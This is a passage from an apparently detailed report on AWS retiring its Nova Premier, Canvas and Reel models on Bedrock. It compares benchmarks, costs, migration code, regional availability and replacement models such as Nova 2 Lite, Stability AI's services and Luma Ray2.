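| **Nova Sonic** | April 2025 | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 | About 17 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 8 October 2026 | 8 April 2027 | About 18 months |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 7 January 2026 | 7 July 2026 | About 21 months |
| **Nova Canvas** | 3 December 2024 | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Almost 22 months |
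| **Nova Reel (first version)** | December 2024 | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Almost 22 months |

Two of the launch dates are estimates. Claude Sonnet 4 probably reached Bedrock on 22 May 2025, the same day as Claude Opus 4, because both model IDs contain the date 14 May 2025. The figure for Llama 3.2 counts from the month Meta released it, and would be shorter if Amazon added the model to Bedrock later.

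Premier is most comparable to Claude Sonnet 4, since both were general-purpose models from the spring of 2025. Premier lasted 502 days, and Sonnet 4 lasted 510 if it launched with Opus 4. Canvas and Reel lasted slightly longer than Llama 3.2. The notice period was six months for each of these models except Opus 4, for which it was eight.

On 30 September, the day Canvas and Reel reached EOL, AWS also moved 26 models from nine other companies to Legacy, with an EOL date of 30 March 2027. They included DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 and several models from Mistral and Qwen. Some were quite new. Z.AI released GLM 4.7 in December 2025, so it will have had at most about 15 months on Bedrock by its EOL date, less than Premier had.

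Unlike Nova customers, customers of those 26 models can run them elsewhere, because all 26 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. A company that depends on Llama 4 can keep using it after March 2027 if it rents or buys the hardware. Premier was not available for download, and according to the independent price listing, Amazon offered no API for it outside Bedrock, so its customers had to switch to a different model once Bedrock removed it.

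## Moving from Nova Premier to another model

On 18 March 2026, five days after Nova Premier became Legacy, AWS published *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock*, which recommends Nova 2 Lite to users of Nova Lite, Nova Pro and Nova Premier. The advice is firmest for Nova Lite users, for whom AWS calls the new model "a direct upgrade". AWS tells Premier users only to "consider" the move, especially for software that uses tools or carries out tasks in several steps, and to check the results on their own work.

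This sent users of Amazon's most expensive Nova text model to one from its budget tier. They had little choice within the family, because Nova 2 Pro, the natural successor, was still in preview. Companies with preview access had a stronger option that also cost less than Premier. *Amazon Steps Forward* lists Nova 2 Pro at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

AWS wrote the guide mainly for Lite and Pro users, and left Premier out of its specification table, price table and final checklist. One of the main benefits it advertised was a context window of a million tokens instead of 300,000, which Premier users already had. AWS also did not mention that Premier's end date was then 180 days away.

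### Does Nova 2 Lite match Premier?

AWS bases its recommendation on Amazon's technical report for the Nova 2 family, which has scores for both models on 16 tests. Nova 2 Lite did better on 14 of them, often by a wide margin. All the scores are out of 100.

| Test | What the model has to do | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions on many subjects | 73.3 | **80.9** |
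| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 56.9 | **79.6** |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 17.3 | **91.0** |
| IF-Bench | Follow precise instructions | 36.2 | **70.8** |
| MultiChallenge | Follow instructions through a conversation | 22.0 | **76.6** |
| LongCodeBench 1M | Answer questions about very long code | 42.0 | **84.0** |
| τ²-bench Telecom | Help a customer by using software tools | 38.3 | **76.0** |
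| BFCL v4 | Call software functions correctly | 53.9 | **60.3** |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 42.4 | **53.6** |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Complete command-line tasks | 11.3 | **32.5** |
| LiveCodeBench | Write code | 31.7 | **71.0** |
| MMMU-Pro | Reason about images | 52.4 | **61.8** |
| RealKIE-FCC Verified | Extract key facts from documents | 54.6 | **62.1** |
| QVHighlights | Find a described moment in a video | 4.5 | **77.2** |
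| OCRBench-v2 | Read text in images | **61.2** | 56.1 |
| ScreenSpot | Locate items on a computer screen | **86.2** | 83.3 |

Amazon does not state how much extended thinking Nova 2 Lite used for these scores, and the amount makes a large difference. Design for Online's *Nova 2.0 Lite (low)*, which republishes measurements by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives a GPQA Diamond score of 69.8 with low thinking. The site's pages for medium and high thinking give 76.8 and 81.1. Amazon's figure of 79.6 is between those two, so Amazon probably used medium or high thinking.

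Thinking is off unless the application asks for it. A company that changed only the model ID would therefore have got a much weaker model than the one in Amazon's table. Design for Online also republishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score:

| Model | Extended thinking | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | None | 19 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Off | 18 |
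| Nova 2 Lite | Low | 24.6 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Medium | 29.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | High | 34.5 |

With thinking off, Nova 2 Lite was roughly as good as Premier overall, and with low thinking it was clearly better. The one-point gap between the first two rows means little, because Artificial Analysis revises the index and the scores may come from different versions. *Amazon Steps Forward* reports that Premier scored 32 on an older version, and a customer who compared that score with Nova 2 Lite's 18 would wrongly conclude that Premier was far better.

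Premier outscored Nova 2 Lite on two of Amazon's tests, which matters to some customers. A company that used Premier to operate software through screenshots had reason to expect slightly worse results from Nova 2 Lite. For scanned forms, the evidence is mixed because Premier was better at reading text in images but Nova 2 Lite was better at extracting key facts from documents.

The tests also leave out much of what companies use a large text model for, such as long summaries, translation and polished writing. The only long-context test with scores for both models consists of questions about computer code that the model answers with a single letter, so it shows little about how well either model would summarise a 400-page contract. The video test measures only whether a model can tell when something happens in a clip. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a document on the model's intended uses, recommends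 that customers assess the model on their own content for each use.

Amazon also claims that Nova 2 Lite is up to five times as fast as Premier. This is hard to confirm because measurements of Premier's speed vary. LLMBase's *Nova Premier vs Nova Pro* puts its output at 64 tokens per second, while Design for Online shows a best figure of 21. Design for Online lists 139 for Nova 2 Lite, which would make it either a little over twice or more than six times as fast as Premier.

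Thinking can cancel Nova 2 Lite's speed advantage. At 64 tokens per second, Premier took about 8 seconds to write a 500-token answer. Nova 2 Lite can write the same answer in less than 4 seconds, but if it first produces 1,500 tokens of thinking, the customer waits about 14 seconds. AWS claims that Nova 2 Lite with thinking "is still cheaper and faster than Premier", which is probably true for many tasks but not all.

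### What the switch saves

A company that sent Premier 100 million input tokens in a month and received 10 million output tokens would have paid $375, based on the independent price listing's rates of $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens. The same usage would cost $55 on Nova 2 Lite, which AWS prices at $0.30 and $2.50.

A customer in the United States may pay slightly more than that. Maxim AI's *us.amazon.nova-2-lite-v1:0 Cost Calculator* lists $0.33 and $2.75 for the model ID that begins with `us.`. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the service's price list, has separate sections for global and regional routing, so the lower price probably applies to customers who let AWS process their requests anywhere in the world.

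AWS also charges for thinking tokens, even though it hides their text from the customer. The migration guide gives no separate rate for them. The table assumes they cost the same as other output tokens, as is usual among AI companies. It also assumes the model writes three thinking tokens for each answer token.

| | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite, global price | Nova 2 Lite, US price |
|---|---|---|---|
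| 100 million input tokens | $250 | $30 | $33 |
| 10 million answer tokens | $125 | $25 | $27.50 |
| **Total without thinking** | **$375** | **$55** | **$60.50** |
| 30 million thinking tokens | – | $75 | $82.50 |
| **Total with thinking** | – | **$130** | **$143** |

Amazon's claim of seven times lower cost fits the totals with thinking off, since $375 is 6.8 times $55. With thinking on, Premier's bill would be less than three times as large, though the company would still save about 65 percent by switching. Amazon's test scores almost certainly depended on thinking, so customers are unlikely to get both the full saving and the full improvement.

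For short requests, thinking can make Nova 2 Lite more expensive than Premier. Suppose a company sorts a million customer messages into categories, with 200 input tokens and a ten-token answer for each. Premier would have cost $625. Nova 2 Lite costs $85 with thinking off, but $1,335 if it uses 500 thinking tokens per message. The company should leave thinking off unless its tests show that the model sorts poorly without it.

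### Changing the application

For an application that already used the Converse API, the smallest possible change is to replace one model ID with another. Several of the model's limits change too. AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* and the AWS model card for Premier give these details:

| | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| ID for US customers | `us.amazon.nova-premier-v1:0` | `us.amazon.nova-2-lite-v1:0` |
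| Other routing options | None | EU, Japan, global |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Longest output | 25,000 tokens | About 64,000 tokens |
| Inputs | Text, images, video | Text, images, video |
| Knowledge ends | October 2024 | October 2025 |

For customers calling from Northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon, the `us.` inference profiles for both models cover those same three Regions, so the move does not send data to a new Region.

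Customers in the EU can run Nova 2 Lite there, whereas Premier ran only in the United States. AWS tells customers outside the US to use the `global.` prefix, but a company that must keep personal data in the EU should use `eu.` instead. In London, Nova 2 Lite is available only through global routing.

To turn on thinking, the developer adds a setting called `reasoningConfig` to the request and chooses an effort level. AWS suggests these uses:

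- **Low:** reviewing code, or analysis that has to weigh several factors
- **Medium:** writing software, calculations with several steps, and tasks that use several tools
- **High:** advanced mathematics, scientific analysis and the design of complex systems

AWS advises customers to start with low effort and raise it only if they need to. Thinking can also break code that worked with Premier, in four ways:

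- **Rejected settings.** At high effort, Bedrock returns an error if the request includes a limit on output tokens or a setting such as temperature, which controls how much the wording varies. The developer has to remove them, and then can't use the token limit to control costs.
- **A different response.** With thinking on, the response contains a block for the hidden thinking before the block with the answer. Code that always reads the first block won't find any answer there, so it should look for the text block.
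- **Timeouts.** Boto3, AWS's software library for Python, stops waiting after 60 seconds by default. A request with thinking can take up to an hour, so AWS recommends raising the limit to 3,600 seconds.
- **Answers cut short.** In AWS's examples, the output limit is 1,024 tokens without thinking and 10,000 at medium effort, presumably because thinking counts towards it. A low limit left over from Premier could stop the model before it finishes its answer.

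Nova 2 Lite also has two built-in tools. Web grounding searches the web and returns citations, which the customer must show to its users. It works only in US Regions and costs extra. The code interpreter runs Python for exact calculations and is available in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Tokyo. Both tools may need additional account permissions. A customer replacing Premier can leave them off until the basic migration works.

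Some customers use a model through another Bedrock feature instead of sending it requests directly. According to AWS, Nova 2 Lite does not support Agents, Knowledge Bases, Flows, prompt management or structured outputs (answers in a guaranteed format). A company whose application depends on one of these features may have to rebuild part of the application or choose a different model.

Customers can fine-tune Nova 2 Lite, which they could not do with Premier. AWS offers fine-tuning on Bedrock and on SageMaker, its service for training models. On-demand use of the customised version costs the same per token as the original.

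### Testing and switching over

A prompt that worked well with Premier may work less well with Nova 2 Lite. AWS published a method for adapting prompts to Nova models in April 2025, before Nova 2 existed. According to AWS News' *Improve Amazon Nova migration performance with data-aware prompt optimization* (2025), developers first measure how the old model performs, then rewrite the prompts, improve them in repeated rounds and compare the two versions in use. In AWS's own trial, accuracy at summarising text rose from 77.75 to 87.75 percent. A poor first result with Nova 2 Lite may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model.

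AWS recommends testing with prompts that resemble the customer's real traffic, paired with expected answers. A script can check response times, token use and answers that must match exactly. A second AI model can grade qualities such as helpfulness, and people should review answers when mistakes would be serious. AWS suggests Bedrock's Model Evaluation feature for the grading, but Nova 2 Lite's model card lists it as unsupported, so customers may need another tool.

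AWS then advises moving live traffic in stages:

1. **Shadow testing.** The application sends each request to both models, but users see only the old model's answers. For the company in the cost example, a month of this without thinking would have added $55 to its $375 bill.
2. **A/B testing.** A small share of users get answers from the new model, and the company compares the results.
3. **Gradual release.** The company increases that share and keeps the ability to switch back.

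All three stages depend on the old model still working, so Premier customers had to complete them before its end date in September. After that, they could no longer compare new answers from both models or switch back to Premier. A company that had saved a few hundred of Premier's answers could still use them as a reference.

No company appears to have published an account of moving from Premier to another model. AWS includes three success stories for Nova 2 Lite in its guide, but doesn't name Premier as the old model in any of them:

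- Siemens made its global search faster and cut its costs by 70 percent compared with an earlier language model.
- Trellix, a security company, improved the accuracy of its threat classification by 39 percent.
- AWS Transform, Amazon's own service for modernising old software, made its tool calls up to 60 percent more efficient.

These are useful evidence that Nova 2 Lite can handle real work, but they don't show whether a Premier customer's own results would get better or worse.

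### Models distilled from Premier

Customers who had used Premier for distillation, which meant training smaller models on its answers, faced a different problem. The smaller models could be versions of Nova Pro, Nova Lite or Nova Micro.

Existing student models distilled from Premier should have kept working, since a trained student makes no calls to Premier. AWS's rules for customised models depend on the status of the base model, and *Amazon models*, an independent listing, showed Pro, Lite and Micro as active in September 2026. AWS does not specifically cover a student whose teacher has retired, but nothing in its policy suggests that it would stop working.

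For some of these customers, the student was also a good replacement for Premier. AWS had found that a distilled Nova Pro matched Premier at choosing tools and calling APIs. At Nova Pro's prices of $0.80 and $3.20, the work in the cost example costs $112, with no thinking tokens to pay for. However, a distilled model may do poorly at anything other than the task it learned.

Training a new student became much harder. AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* still listed Premier as a teacher in late September, after its end date, so customers have to check that list against the retirement dates:

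| Teacher | Possible students | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Nova Pro, Lite, Micro | Past its end date |
| Nova Pro | Nova Lite, Micro | Active |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Smaller Llama models | Retired in July |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | Smaller Llama models | Legacy, ending in March 2027 |
| Claude models | None | AWS has suspended distillation, with no date for its return |

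Nova Pro was probably the only teacher still usable for new work. The Llama teachers could answer prompts until March 2027, but every Llama student in AWS's list was either retired or Legacy, and AWS does not allow new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. SageMaker offered no alternative, as AWS's *Amazon Nova distillation* lists the same two Amazon teachers, Nova Pro and Premier.

This left no teacher for Nova Pro, the student in AWS's example. The list also included no Nova 2 models, as teachers or students. A company that needs to update a distilled Pro model could try ordinary fine-tuning on answers it saved from Premier, or try fine-tuning Nova 2 Lite on them.

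### Models from other companies

Premier customers could also switch to a non-Nova model on Bedrock. The table uses AWS's US list prices from August 2026, when many of them would have been choosing a replacement. The last column gives the cost of the same 100 million input and 10 million output tokens, without extra thinking.

| Model | Company | Input / output price per million tokens | Context window | Cost of the example |
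|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Amazon | $2.50 / $12.50 | 1 million | $375 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | $0.30 / $2.50 | 1 million | $55 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | $2.20 / $13.20 | 1 million, at a higher price above 272,000 | $352 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.22 / $1.32 | 1 million, at a higher price above 272,000 | $35.20 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Qwen | $0.53 / $2.66 | 256,000 | $79.60 |

Terra cost almost the same as Premier, so a company could switch to it without changing its budget much. Luna was cheaper than even Nova 2 Lite, but OpenAI's price advantage disappeared for very long requests. If every request in the example needed the larger window, Luna would cost $63.80 and Terra $638, while Nova 2 Lite would still cost $55. A customer who had chosen Premier for its million-token window therefore had a good reason to consider Nova 2 Lite first.

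Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a promotional price of $2 and $10 until 31 August, which puts the example at $300. The standard price of $3 and $15 then raised that to $450, two weeks before Premier's end date.

Customers who sent Premier only text had the widest choice. Many text models accept still images but not video, so a company that analysed video had to check each candidate's model card for video support first. Nova 2 Lite accepts both. Qwen also designed Qwen3 VL for images and video, but its context window is about a quarter the size of Premier's.

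AWS offered Terra and Luna in the same three US Regions as Premier. Qwen3 VL was also available in other Regions, including Ireland, Tokyo and London, at higher prices. In London it cost $0.82 and $4.12, about 55 percent more than in the US. A British company that had to restrict where AWS processed its data might still have preferred Qwen3 VL to Nova 2 Lite.

Finally, customers had to consider how long the replacement would last. A company that moved from Premier to Llama 4 or Kimi K2 Thinking in early September would have received another retirement notice before the end of the month. Nova 2 Lite had no end date, but AWS guaranteed it only until 2 December 2026. Since then, its customers have been able to count only on six months' notice.

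## Replacing Nova Canvas and Nova Reel

Unlike Nova Premier customers, Canvas and Reel customers could not move to another Amazon model, because Amazon named no successor to either model and had nothing similar generally available. On Reel's documentation page, AWS directs customers looking for alternatives to its general list of Bedrock models, which still included both Canvas and Reel in early November.

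Amazon's older image model, Titan Image Generator G1 v2, was not an alternative either, because it reached its end date at the end of June and was gone from the list by November. Some Titan customers may have had to move twice. Under Bedrock's six-month rule, AWS should have announced Titan's retirement by the end of 2025, when Canvas was the obvious Amazon model to switch to. A company that switched to Canvas in January had less than three months before it became Legacy too, and a company that waited until April could no longer start using it.

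From October 2026, Bedrock had no generally available Amazon model for making images or video. Nova 2 Omni could make images but had never left preview. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December for software engineering and other multi-step tasks.

The remaining options on Bedrock came from two outside companies. Stability AI had 16 image models and editing services there, and Luma AI had one video model, Ray2. In early November, AWS listed no retirement date for any of them.

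### What Canvas did and what can replace it

At launch, AWS promoted inpainting, outpainting and background removal as editing features of Canvas. *Amazon Nova Canvas*, a third-party listing from October 2025, also lists virtual try-on and style controls. Stability AI splits these features across separate services and has no equivalent for some of them.

| Canvas function | What it did | Closest option on Bedrock | Match |
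|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | Made an image from a description | Stable Image Core, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Stable Image Ultra | Close |
| Inpainting | Redrew part of an image or replaced an object in it | Inpaint, Search and Replace, Erase Object | Close |
| Outpainting | Drew new surroundings for the subject | Outpaint to extend an image, Inpaint to change its background | Close, but may need two services |
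| Background removal | Cut out the subject | Remove Background | Close |
| Colour guidance | Kept an image to a chosen set of colours | Style Guide, Search and Recolor | Partial |
| Virtual try-on | Put a garment from one photo on a person in another | – | **None** |
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model on a customer's own images | – | **None** |

Customers can choose from three models to make new images. AWS's *Stability AI models* recommends Core for fast, cheap work such as a retailer's product pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for large amounts of marketing material or game art, and Ultra for photorealistic images in luxury advertising.

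Customers who switch to Stable Diffusion 3.5 may notice a drop in quality. *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices* reports that Canvas, at launch, scored higher than that model on ImageReward, a measure of which images people prefer. But general preferences are a poor guide to how well a model draws a particular company's products, so customers should try all three with their own prompts.

Amazon and Stability AI use the word "outpainting" differently. In Canvas, it could mean extending a picture or replacing everything behind its subject, but Stability's Outpaint only extends a picture beyond its edges. A shop that used Canvas to change the background of a kettle photo from a warehouse shelf to a sunny kitchen would need Stability's Inpaint instead, with a mask (a second image that marks the area to redraw) covering the old background.

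Colour guidance let a customer give Canvas a list of colour codes, such as those for a drinks brand's red and green. Style Guide imitates the general look of a reference image, while Search and Recolor changes the colour of a single object. Neither accepts a list of colours, so a company with strict brand rules may have to correct the colours in image-editing software.

Fashion retailers lost the most, because no Stability service on Bedrock copies a garment from one photo to another. Inpaint can dress a person in "a blue denim jacket", but it generates a new jacket, so a shopper can't see how a particular one, with its own buttons and cut, would look. A retailer that offered virtual try-on through Canvas had to find a provider outside Bedrock or remove the feature.

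Some of Stability's services go beyond editing. Three enlarge images, and another, Control Sketch, turns a rough drawing into a finished picture.

### What Reel did and what can replace it

Reel's first version made clips of up to six seconds. The second could make videos of up to 120 seconds by joining six-second shots, and AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel* describes two ways to do this. In automated mode, the customer wrote one prompt of up to 4,000 characters and chose a length, and Reel planned the shots. In manual mode, the customer wrote a prompt for each shot and could add a starting image. In both modes, Reel delivered the complete video and the separate shots.

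Luma's Ray2 covers the short clips but not the long videos:

| Reel function | Ray2 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Short clip from a description | Yes, 5 or 9 seconds | Close |
| Short clip from a starting image | Yes, and the customer can also set the final image | Close |
| Camera movement described in the prompt | No separate setting, but the prompt can describe it | Needs testing |
| Long video from a prompt for each shot | Customer makes the clips separately and joins them | Partial |
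| Long video from one prompt | – | **None** |
| Delivery to S3 storage | Yes | Close |

Ray2 launched on Bedrock without the ability to generate video from images, which Luma added in July 2025, according to AWS's *Image-to-video generation support for Luma AI's Ray2 now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). Ray2 also makes looping clips and offers seven aspect ratios, including square and vertical ones for social media.

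Replacing Reel's long videos takes much more work. A 120-second video needs at least 14 Ray2 clips, or 16 to reach that length exactly (ten nine-second clips and six five-second clips). The developer has to divide the script into shots, send a request for each one, wait for them to finish and join the files with other software.

AWS's *Luma AI models* estimates four to eight minutes for a nine-second clip and two to five minutes for a five-second one. The 16 clips would take 52 to 110 minutes if made one after another. The customer can shorten this by running several jobs at once, within the account's limits.

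The joined video may also look less consistent. *Build creative applications with Amazon Nova*, an AWS page copied on letscooking.netlify.app, advertises "style consistency across shots" as a feature of Reel's second version. With Ray2, the developer can make each join smoother by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, but a character's face or the lighting may still change gradually over 16 clips.

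### Customers in Europe and Japan

The table shows where Canvas and Reel ran and where Bedrock offered the replacements on 1 November, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

| | Northern Virginia | Ohio | Oregon | Ireland | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas, until retirement | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nova Reel (first version), until retirement | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
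| Nova Reel (second version), until retirement | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stability's three image generators | No | No | **Yes** | No | No |
| Stability's 13 editing services | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No |
| Luma Ray2 | No | No | **Yes** | No | No |

Bedrock therefore had no dedicated image or video generator in Europe or Japan after September. A company in Dublin or Tokyo can still call the Oregon endpoint if it is allowed to send the data to the United States.

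Whether a company may send a request to Oregon depends partly on what the request contains. The prompt "a bowl of ramen on a wooden table" contains no personal data, but a customer's photo does, and a picture of an unreleased product may be a trade secret. The company could send requests like the first to Oregon and process the others in a region closer to its own. Its lawyers should decide which requests it can send, since some contracts forbid sending any data abroad.

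Storing the output in Europe doesn't solve the problem for video, because Ray2 delivers its files to an S3 bucket (a storage folder) that AWS says must be in the same Region as the Bedrock service. A European customer's finished video therefore arrives in Oregon first, even if the customer immediately copies it to Frankfurt.

European and Japanese customers lost less of Reel than American customers did, because their own Regions had only the first version, which made six-second clips. Those who made two-minute videos were already using the Virginia Region.

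A company that must keep image generation in Europe or Japan can rent servers there and run an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It has to maintain the servers and pay for them even when nobody is making images. Larger businesses also need a commercial licence from Stability. This option makes more sense for a studio that produces thousands of images a day than for a shop that needs 50 a month.

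Many American customers have to change Regions too. An application that called Canvas in Northern Virginia must use an Oregon endpoint for Stability's image generators. It can keep using a Virginia endpoint for the editing services, though AWS may process those requests in any of the three US Regions.

### Changing the application

Canvas had one model ID for all its functions, and the application chose between them with a field called `taskType`. Each Stability service has its own ID and request format. To make a new image with Canvas, a developer wrote something like this:

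```
{
  "taskType": "TEXT_IMAGE",
  "textToImageParams": {"text": "a red kettle in a sunny kitchen"},
  "imageGenerationConfig": {"width": 1024, "height": 1024, "numberOfImages": 1}
}
```

Stable Image Core needs only the description, as AWS's *Stable Image Core request and response* shows:

```
{"prompt": "a red kettle in a sunny kitchen"}
```

The new request is simpler, but the developer has to do more than delete the other fields. Core accepts an aspect ratio instead of an exact width and height, so an application that needs images of a fixed size may have to crop or enlarge them. Canvas could make images of up to 4.2 megapixels, so a company that printed them at full size may also need one of Stability's enlarging services.

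An application that used all of Canvas's basic functions now needs at least four services: an image generator, Inpaint, Outpaint and Remove Background. The developer has to set up permissions, check the usage limit, handle errors and test the results for each one. Failures are also harder to trace. If a shop's software cuts out a product with one service and draws a new background with another, a ragged edge in the final image could come from either step.

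Reel's customers have an easier job if they made only short clips. Reel and Ray2 both use the Bedrock operation `StartAsyncInvoke`, so code that starts jobs, checks on them and collects the files can stay much the same, apart from the new Region and bucket. The instructions for the video itself have to change:

| | Nova Reel | Ray2 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompt for one clip | 512 characters | 5,000 characters |
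| Clip length | 6 seconds | 5 or 9 seconds |
| Resolution | 720p | 540p or 720p |
| Starting image | Exactly 1,280 × 720 pixels | From 512 × 512 to 4,096 × 4,096 pixels |
| Image formats | PNG, JPEG | PNG, JPEG |

Prompts and starting images from Reel fit within Ray2's limits, so customers can reuse them. But a request for a six-second clip will fail, so the developer has to either accept five seconds or generate nine and trim the end.

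The old prompts may still need rewriting. AWS advised Reel customers to write prompts like captions ("a black train moving through a lush mountain range") and to avoid commands and negatives such as "no cats". Luma claims in its Ray2 listing that the model needs only natural language. Caption-style prompts should work as a starting point, but the same prompt will produce a different video.

As with Premier, customers who moved after the end date can compare the new model only with output they had saved from the old one. The comparison is a better test if they also saved the prompts.

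### Watermarks, moderation and legal protection

Canvas and Reel included safeguards that customers may have taken for granted. Canvas had controls for watermarking and content moderation. Reel put an invisible watermark in every video, and its second version added Content Credentials, a record inside the file that identifies the model and platform used to make it.

A company that relied on these marks to identify AI-made material has to check whether its new model adds similar ones. If it doesn't, the company may need to label the files itself. The retirement did not remove the marks from existing files, and anyone can still read an old video's Content Credentials with public tools such as Verify.

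Reel also checked prompts and finished videos with filters that customers could not turn off. In AWS's own tests, the second version blocked 96.4 percent of about 1,300 harmful prompts and accepted 92.1 percent of harmless ones.

A replacement may filter content more strictly or more leniently than the Nova model did. Before switching, a customer should test it with some prompts that it ought to refuse and some ordinary ones from its own business. A toy company could lose a lot of time if the filter blocks water pistols. For a public website, a filter that lets too much through is the greater risk. Bedrock provides some protection that doesn't depend on Reel, including automated checks for abuse and for images of child sexual abuse.

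Legal protection may be the most important difference for advertisers. AWS offers uncapped indemnity for the output of generally available Nova models. For example, if another company claims that a Reel video infringes its copyright, AWS protects the customer against the claim, subject to conditions in its service terms.

AWS makes that promise about its own models, and customers should not assume it extends to Stability's or Luma's. To use Ray2, a customer must accept Luma's licence agreement, according to AWS Marketplace's *Luma Ray2 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*. An advertising agency's lawyers should read that agreement before a campaign starts to check whether Luma covers copyright claims and, if so, up to what amount.

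Nova 2 Omni is in preview, not generally available, so the indemnity doesn't seem to cover it. This is another reason not to use it in place of Canvas in published work.

### Price

Moving from Canvas to Stable Image Core doesn't have to cost more. CloudPrice, a site that compares AI prices, lists Core at 4 cents an image on Bedrock, the same price Amazon charged for a Canvas image of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Stability charges customers who buy directly 3 cents an image.

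Suppose an online retailer makes 10,000 product pictures a month at that size:

| Model | Price per image | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | $0.04 | $400 |
| Stable Image Core on Bedrock | $0.04 | $400 |
| Stable Image Core directly from Stability | $0.03 | $300 |

These figures assume that each request produces one finished image. If the retailer rejects half of Core's images and regenerates each of those once, its Bedrock bill rises to $600. The editing services have their own prices, so removing backgrounds would add to the bill.

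Generating video with Ray2 costs far more than it did with Reel. Pump's *Amazon Nova Pricing*, which also covers Nova 2, still lists Reel at its launch price of 8 cents per second. On AWS Marketplace, Ray2 costs $1.50 per second at 720p, almost 19 times as much. At 540p, it costs 75 cents per second, more than nine times Reel's price.

The next table shows the cost for a company that makes 200 short advertising clips a month.

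| Model and clip length | Cost per clip | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel, 6 seconds at 720p | $0.48 | $96 |
| Ray2, 5 seconds at 540p | $3.75 | $750 |
| Ray2, 5 seconds at 720p | $7.50 | $1,500 |
| Ray2, 9 seconds at 540p | $6.75 | $1,350 |
| Ray2, 9 seconds at 720p | $13.50 | $2,700 |

If the clips have to fill a six-second advertising slot, the company must pay for nine seconds and discard three, which raises its monthly 720p bill from $96 to $2,700. On its old budget, it could afford 12 five-second clips at 720p, compared with the 200 clips it got from Reel.

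Failed attempts also cost more at these prices. A designer who made three versions of a clip with Reel and kept the best one spent $1.44. Three five-second versions from Ray2 cost $22.50 at 720p, and Luma gives no refunds. Designers can save money by testing ideas at 540p and making only the final version at 720p.

A two-minute video cost $9.60 with Reel. With Ray2, the same length costs $180 at 720p, and joining the clips takes additional time. Few companies that used Reel for cheap, long videos are likely to find Ray2 a worthwhile replacement.

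### What happened to fine-tuned Canvas models

Some customers had fine-tuned Canvas to draw their own products or follow a house style. AWS appears to have made no exception for these versions when it retired Canvas, so they almost certainly stopped working at the same time as the base model.

Customers can't move a fine-tuned Canvas model elsewhere because Amazon never released the model's weights. They still have their training images, which they can use to fine-tune an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large outside Bedrock.

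Stability's Style Guide is a cheaper option to try first. A children's publisher that trained Canvas on its watercolour illustrations could supply one illustration as a reference and may get the right look without training. Style Guide is less likely to help a company that needs its cartoon mascot to have the same details in every picture, such as the correct number of stripes.

Companies should also check their accounts for fine-tuned models they can no longer use. AWS's August 2026 price list includes a storage charge of $1.95 a month for each customised copy of some models, including Llama 2. The charge is small, but a company that made dozens of experimental versions could keep paying for them for years without noticing.

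### Leaving Bedrock

Customers have a wider choice outside Bedrock. AWS offers OpenAI's text models and Google's Gemma models, but its November list included neither company's dedicated image generators. OpenAI's image generators are available through other services. For example, Netlify's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst and Flare now available in AI Gateway* announces that the web-hosting company's customers can use two of them without their own OpenAI API keys.

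A company that moves to another provider needs a new contract and possibly a new security review, and its developers have to replace whatever AWS handled for them, such as access permissions and delivery to S3. For images, the price difference alone may not justify this work. The retailer in the example would save $100 a month by buying Core directly from Stability, which would not pay for many hours of a developer's time.

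Customers who leave Bedrock can still face model retirements. CloudPrice lists several of Google's image models as deprecated, including three versions of Imagen 4 and the preview of Gemini 3 Pro Image. Developers who expect to change models again can keep each provider's code in a separate part of the application, so that the next move affects only that part.

Staying on Bedrock is also risky because customers there depend on one company for images and another for video. Ray2 arrived in January 2025, so its guaranteed 12 months have passed and Luma could retire it at any time with six months' notice. If Luma did so before another company brought a video model to Bedrock, customers would have to leave the service to keep making videos.

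No company appears to have published an account of replacing Canvas or Reel. The closest evidence is two customer reviews of Ray2 on AWS Marketplace, both written in 2025, before Amazon announced Reel's retirement. One reviewer praised its realistic people but would have used it much more "if it were more economical". The other called it "massively overpriced" and was switching to a different model. Two reviews are very little evidence, but both customers complained about Ray2's price when Reel was still available for about a nineteenth as much.

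## What remained of the Nova line, and Amazon Ergo

Amazon retired its image and video models without naming successors, but it kept most of its generally available text and speech models on Bedrock. In early November, AWS listed seven Nova models that Amazon had not retired: Micro, Lite and Pro from the first generation, plus Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Nova 2.5 Sonic and Multimodal Embeddings. On 1 December, Amazon added Ergo, a large text model without the Nova name.

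### The surviving models

| Model | Use | Launched | End of 12-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | Fast, cheap text work | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Nova Lite | Low-cost work with text, images and video | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Nova Pro | Harder tasks with the same inputs | December 2024 | December 2025 |
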